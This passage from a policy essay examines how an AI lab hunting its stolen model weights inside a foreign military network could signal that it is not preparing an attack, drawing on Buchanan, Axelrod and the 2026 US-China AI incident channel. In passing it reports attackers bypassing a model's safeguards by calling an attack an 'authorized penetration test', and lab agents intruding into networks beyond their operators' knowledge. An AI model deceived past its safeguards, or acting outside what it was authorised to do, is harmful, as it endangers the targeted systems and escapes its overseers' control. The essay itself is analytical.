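These finds often depended on the attackers' carelessness or bad luck, and a well-run lab might leave much less behind. According to the same Help Net Security article, the security company Kaspersky examined another campaign in which the AI model ran on the attackers' own server. The implant on the victim's machine contained no AI and only carried out the commands it received, so officers who captured such an implant would have no AI model to query. Lohn also expects that an agent small enough to run inside the target's network might be severely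 limited.

Lohn notes that a defender unable to capture an attacker's AI system could study a similar one. A government that had stolen the lab's model weights might already have such a system. If it also recovered the agent's instructions, it could give them to the stolen model and observe how it behaved. The result would be less reliable if the lab was using a newer model or had trained its agents differently.

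An agent could also answer honestly and be wrong, because it knows only what its operators have told it. Lee reports that the hackers who attacked Taiwan's government in July 2026 got past their model's safeguards by describing the attack as an "authorized penetration test". If anyone had asked that agent about its purpose, it might have said that it was checking the network's security with the owner's permission. A state that sent an agent under a lab's cover could likewise tell the agent that it was only recovering stolen property.

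Lohn himself is doubtful because the people behind an agent can probably update it quickly. An agent that passes every test on Monday could receive new instructions on Tuesday, and the tests would not have shown what its owners planned. He therefore expects such questioning to be more useful for explaining an attack afterwards than for predicting one. In the crisis example, even if the officers established beyond doubt that the agent had orders only to delete the lab's model, their leaders would still have to guess its next orders.

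## Could the lab or its government make the purpose clear?

Officers who find a lab's agent in their network have to guess its purpose from the traces it leaves, so the lab might want to explain itself. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, by Buchanan and Cunningham, describes two obstacles for any intruder who tries this. One is that if the intruder admits which networks it has entered and why, the target can use the admission to throw it out.

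The target also has little reason to believe what an intruder says about its purpose, because even an intruder who tells the truth can change its purpose later. The target may not notice a signal meant to reassure it.

The two obstacles are connected. Vague statements rarely endanger the lab's operation, but they persuade nobody. Telling the target precisely what access it has makes the lab more believable, because it is giving up access that an attacker would want to keep.

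### Costly signals

A costly signal is one that an intruder with worse aims would not find worth sending. A high price alone does not make a signal convincing, since a government planning an attack can usually afford more than a lab can. What matters is how the cost compares with the benefit of being believed:

for the lab: cost of the signal < benefit of being believed

for an attacker: cost of the signal > benefit of being believed

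If the stolen model is in a foreign trade ministry, the lab can stay out of the air defence network without losing anything, while an attacker would have to give up its target to do the same.

*How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (Axelrod, 2022) gives examples of costly signals between governments. Leaders might accept part of the blame for a crisis, or show respect by using the other side's formal titles. Such gestures make it harder for leaders to rally their own public for more hostilities, so those who want to continue the conflict have a reason to avoid them. A lab has no public to rally and would have to sacrifice something else, usually its access to the network.

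In the earlier crisis example, the officers put the probability of attack preparation at 72%. Suppose 80% of labs recovering a model would send a certain signal. How much the signal should change that estimate depends on how many spies and attackers would send it too. These shares are again assumed for illustration.

| Share of spies and attackers who send the same signal | Probability of attack preparation afterwards |
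|---|---|
| 80% | 72% |
| 40% | about 60% |
| 10% | about 30% |

### What the lab could do

| Option | Could an attacker copy it cheaply? | What it would cost the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the target beforehand | Yes, if the notice is vague; no, if it names the machines | Surprise, and probably the stolen copy |
| Identify itself in the implant | An outsider could not forge a digital signature, but a state working with the lab could use one | Secrecy, and protection from prosecution |
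| Limit what the implant can do | Only by giving up that implant as a weapon | The ability to adapt, watch or delete |
| Stay out of military and operational technology networks | Yes, for a while | Any copy held there |
| Disclose the intrusion afterwards | Yes, by disclosing only part of it | Remaining access, its methods and possibly a lawsuit |
| Let a third party inspect the logs | Yes, by keeping some activity out of the logs | Confidential records, and control over who sees them |

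Precise advance notice of an intrusion would be convincing, because an attacker who gave it would lose access before using it. But the lab would lose access too, and the thieves could move the weights to a disconnected disk within hours. The lab might instead publish a general policy of searching for stolen copies wherever they are. A state could use that policy as cover for an attack, so it would be weak evidence of any particular intruder's purpose.

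Some information is useful even though the lab can provide it easily. If the defence ministry learned from the lab that the lab's AI model had been stolen, and received a test for the model's watermark, it could run the test itself. A positive result would not prove that the intruder was harmless, but in the earlier calm-period example, learning of the theft lowered the probability of attack preparation from 71% to 28%. However, the message would also warn the thieves.

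The lab could identify itself by putting a digital signature in the implant, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A third country could not fake the signature without stealing the key, so it would be much better evidence than a note with the lab's name on it. However, it would show only who signed the implant. If the American government were using the lab as cover, the lab could sign the government's implant. The target could also search its other machines for the signature and remove every implant that carried it.

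The lab could make its purpose clearer by limiting what its implant can do. It could write software that only tests files for its model's pattern, cannot load new instructions and deletes itself after two weeks. The officers could confirm these limits by examining the code, without trusting the lab. But they would learn only what that implant could do. An intruder that also held an administrator's password could return with other tools. The lab also couldn't use such a limited implant to delete the model, because that would require much the same power over the government's files as an attacker would need.

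The target can observe whether an intruder stays out of its military networks and operational technology. An attacker can also stay out during the early months of an intrusion, so this restraint is persuasive only if the intruder had an easy way into the operational technology and left it unused for a long time. A lab could show this restraint if the copy of its model was in a civilian ministry. If the armed forces had the copy, the lab would have to choose between reassuring them and reaching its model.

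Disclosing an intrusion afterwards works best if the lab lists every machine, account and tool it used, because the target can compare the list with its own records, and one omission would discredit the rest. An attacker could disclose one implant and keep a better one, and would willingly do so if it had already copied everything it wanted. Disclosure also has to come soon. OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which would be far too slow in a military crisis.

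The lab could write down its purpose before the intrusion and publish a checksum of the document. If it later released the document, anyone could confirm that it had not invented the explanation after the intrusion was discovered. But an attacker could prepare a false statement in the same way, or prepare several and release whichever suited it.

A third party could inspect the agent's instructions and activity log. If the lab sent the inspector checksums of the log every hour, the inspector could detect later changes, but the lab could still run another agent that never appeared in the log. The inspector would also have to be acceptable to both sides. METR explained the motives of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack, but Beijing or Moscow might not trust an American non-profit, and neither would want an outsider reading logs that contained its military files.

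Independent researchers have done similar work without either government's permission. In his reply to the reviews by Nye and colleagues, Buchanan notes that security researchers have exposed operations that probably cost tens of millions of dollars. He also notes that competing companies' analyses often agree, and that civil society groups such as Citizen Lab do not work for profit. Several independent examinations that reached the same result would be harder to dismiss than one, but they would still show only what the intruder had done so far.

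### Showing that the intrusion has stopped

The lab may at some point want to leave and have the target know that it has left. Axelrod explains why this is hard by comparing it with the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Soviet Union could see that American forces were on high alert and preparing to invade Cuba, so it could also see when the United States lowered the alert. Most hacking requires no visible mobilisation, so the other side would not notice if a government told its hackers to stand down.

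A network that an intruder has left looks much like one where the intruder has hidden better. If the lab deleted its implants on the way out, the officers might think it was destroying evidence. If the lab instead disabled the implants, left them in place and told the officers where to find them, the officers could inspect them, but would still have to search for others.

Someone else could also spoil the lab's withdrawal. Axelrod warns that third parties who want a conflict to continue can undermine attempts to end it, especially since attribution is hard. If a foreign intelligence service broke into the same military network a day after the lab had promised to leave, the officers would probably conclude that the lab had lied. They might reach that conclusion even without a new intrusion, because officers who have just found one intruder will look hard at every unfamiliar login. Axelrod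 cites the Gulf of Tonkin incident, in which President Johnson treated ambiguous signs as a second North Vietnamese attack that probably never happened.

Axelrod recommends that states build cyber weapons they can turn off, control them centrally and be able to restrain allies, proxies and patriotic hackers. He also proposes that they announce this as official policy. A lab that sent AI agents would need the same control, because its promise to stop would be worth little if it did not know everything its agents were doing. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that a lab might not have that control, since the company discovered some of its agents' intrusions only weeks later.

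### Asking the government to act

The lab could take its evidence to the American government and leave any pursuit to intelligence or law enforcement agencies, which can have the legal authority to enter foreign networks that the lab probably lacks. The government's diplomats can also speak to the other side's leaders, and it can offer what a company cannot, such as an exchange of concessions or a promise to restrain its own forces. It will have to deal with the other government again, so being caught in a lie would harm its interests beyond the dispute over one model.

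The disadvantage is that a target that knows who ordered the operation can no longer doubt that a state directed it, and Kollars thought that doubt might restrain a government. The target would also have more reason to fear a change of purpose, because an intelligence agency has many uses for access to a rival's military network. The lab might also object, because an agency that found the stolen model in use might prefer to watch it for a year, while the lab would want it gone.

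The government might be tempted to use the lab as a front to maintain that doubt, but this could make discovery more dangerous. Axelrod lists several features of cyber attacks that tend to provoke a desire for revenge, including a disguise that makes the attack seem to come from a non-combatant. A target that wants revenge may give little thought to the downsides of retaliating.

If the target did retaliate, the American government could try to prevent a series of reprisals by responding a little less strongly than the target had. Axelrod calls this "generous tit-for-tat", a term from the study of a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. He and Jianzhong Wu found earlier that this strategy works better when there are misunderstandings than one that always responds in full. A private lab could not use this strategy effectively because it cannot decide how its government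 responds.

On balance, the lab should involve its government before anyone enters a foreign military network. Much of the benefit of involving it comes from diplomacy and from having somebody responsible for the consequences, and neither requires an intrusion.

### Responses that need no intrusion

Prosecutors could indict the people who stole the weights, the Treasury could impose sanctions, and either the lab or the government could publish its evidence. The thieves' government might resent these measures, but it would not mistake them for preparation to disable an air defence network. Although they would not recover the model, they could make future thefts riskier for the thieves and warn potential victims that hackers may use the model against them.

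They can also damage the relationship that governments rely on to avoid misreading each other. According to Buchanan and Cunningham, the United States and China made promising moves in 2013 towards an official dialogue on cyber issues that could have included military operations. In 2014 the American defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, arranged a briefing for Chinese officials on American military cyber strategy. The Justice Department then indicted PLA officers for industrial espionage, and the effort collapsed. The two countries began talks on cybercrime in 2015, but as far as Buchanan and Cunningham knew in 2020, an official dialogue on military cyber operations had never met.

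A quieter response might avoid this. Axelrod suggests that governments sometimes respond in a way that the other side's leaders will notice but its public will not, so that the leaders don't feel forced to hit back. Sometimes those leaders might not admit that an attack took place. When Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in 2007, Syria chose not to acknowledge the attack because any effective response would have risked a dangerous escalation. An American official could similarly confront the thieves' government in private, with the threat of publicity held in reserve.

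A private protest does not warn other labs or the people the model might harm, and it puts less pressure on the thieves than a public one would. The lab would also have to trust its own government to follow up.

### Buchanan's remedies for states

Buchanan sides with scholars who think states can reduce a security dilemma but not escape it. In her review for Nye and colleagues, Rebecca Slayton summarises his three proposals. The first is to improve baseline defences, the ordinary precautions that make intrusions harder. Buchanan notes in his book that most successful intrusions exploit known flaws that the victims could have repaired. Better defences would leave a state with fewer intrusions to interpret in a crisis. For an AI lab, they might prevent the theft that would lead to a pursuit.

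Buchanan also wants the most capable states to build trust between themselves. His third proposal is for states to signal good intentions through sacrifices that make everyone safer, such as supporting stronger encryption or reporting zero-day vulnerabilities to software makers. Reporting a vulnerability gives up a way into other countries' networks, so a state that planned to use it would not want to report it. But the signal is weaker than it looks, because a state could report the vulnerabilities it no longer needs and keep the best ones, and outsiders cannot tell how many it has kept.

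Slayton points out that Buchanan argues in one chapter that arms control agreements, defensive doctrines and unilateral restraint fail to show peaceful intentions in cyberspace, yet later in the book recommends policies to signal such intentions. The two positions are compatible if the later signals require a government to give something up. Reporting a flaw so that it gets repaired is a stronger signal than stating a doctrine, because the repair remains even if the government changes its mind.

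Buchanan and Cunningham also suggest two more modest steps. The first is for US Cyber Command to explain how it manages the risk that others will misread its intrusions, much as the American government in 2016 published its procedures for deciding whether to disclose software flaws. The second is for scholars to raise the problem with the PLA. Because China keeps its operations secret, they propose discussing a case in which one side wrongly blames the other for a third party's intrusion. A private lab trying to track down its weights would be a good example of such a third party.

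### The channel that was missing

In 2020, according to Buchanan and Cunningham, the United States had three ways to discuss a cyber incident with Russia: a direct line between the White House and the Kremlin, a link between the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for use outside crises, and a link between their computer emergency teams for technical details. With China it had only a police hotline for cybercrime and a general defence hotline set up in 2008. Officials could discuss an intrusion on the defence hotline, but they would probably not be cyber specialists. That could slow the conversation and make a misreading more likely.

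They might also get no answer. After meeting his Chinese counterpart in 2017, General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he still wanted a round-the-clock link that "can actually be used in a crisis". Axelrod writes that China had apparently cut off the line twice for long periods to protest against American actions, and he argues that governments need a hotline most when they are angriest with each other.

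The United States and China took a step towards filling the gap on 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that they agreed to create a channel for incidents and a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which describe the channel in almost the same words, except that the White House uses "SI", for super intelligence, the name President Trump prefers. Neither quoted passage mentions private companies.

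The White House gave no start date for the channel, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), and did not explain which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to reveal. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the channel again on 10 November but did not say whether it was working.

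Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI but did not explain them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent later said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is open. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

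### Would it cover a private lab?

It is unclear from the public texts whether the channel covers what companies do, but Bessent's remarks suggest that it might. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026), he said before the September summit that the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks such as uncontrolled AI agents and cyber attacks by non-state actors. A lab is a non-state actor, and the OpenAI incidents had just shown what a lab's agents could do.

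In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely reason for a call would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. A lab's search for its weights would fit that description. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, an agent that only searched through files might not warrant a call, even if it alarmed the officers who found it.

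Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divided possible incidents into two groups: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. A lab's pursuit of stolen weights fits neither group neatly, because the lab would enter the network on purpose but would not consider itself an attacker. In comments reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether "incident" would include a stolen model or an intrusion carried out with AI. A pursuit would involve both, and the two governments could disagree about which one to report as the incident.

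The American government also has to know what its companies are doing before it can tell China. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying the other side. Without such rules, an American official who received a call about the lab's agent might truthfully say they knew nothing about it. OpenAI might have said the same if Australia had asked about the Medicare breach in July.

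Even with a working channel, the second of Buchanan and Cunningham's obstacles would remain. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagined AI agents from one country entering sensitive infrastructure in the other and found it unclear how either government would show that "a deliberate attack was not underway". An official would blame a private lab as readily when planning an attack as when telling the truth. The call would be more convincing if the American side ordered the lab to stop and sent a list of the accounts and machines the lab had used. Chinese technicians could then start checking the list within hours, while their leaders still had time to wait for the result.
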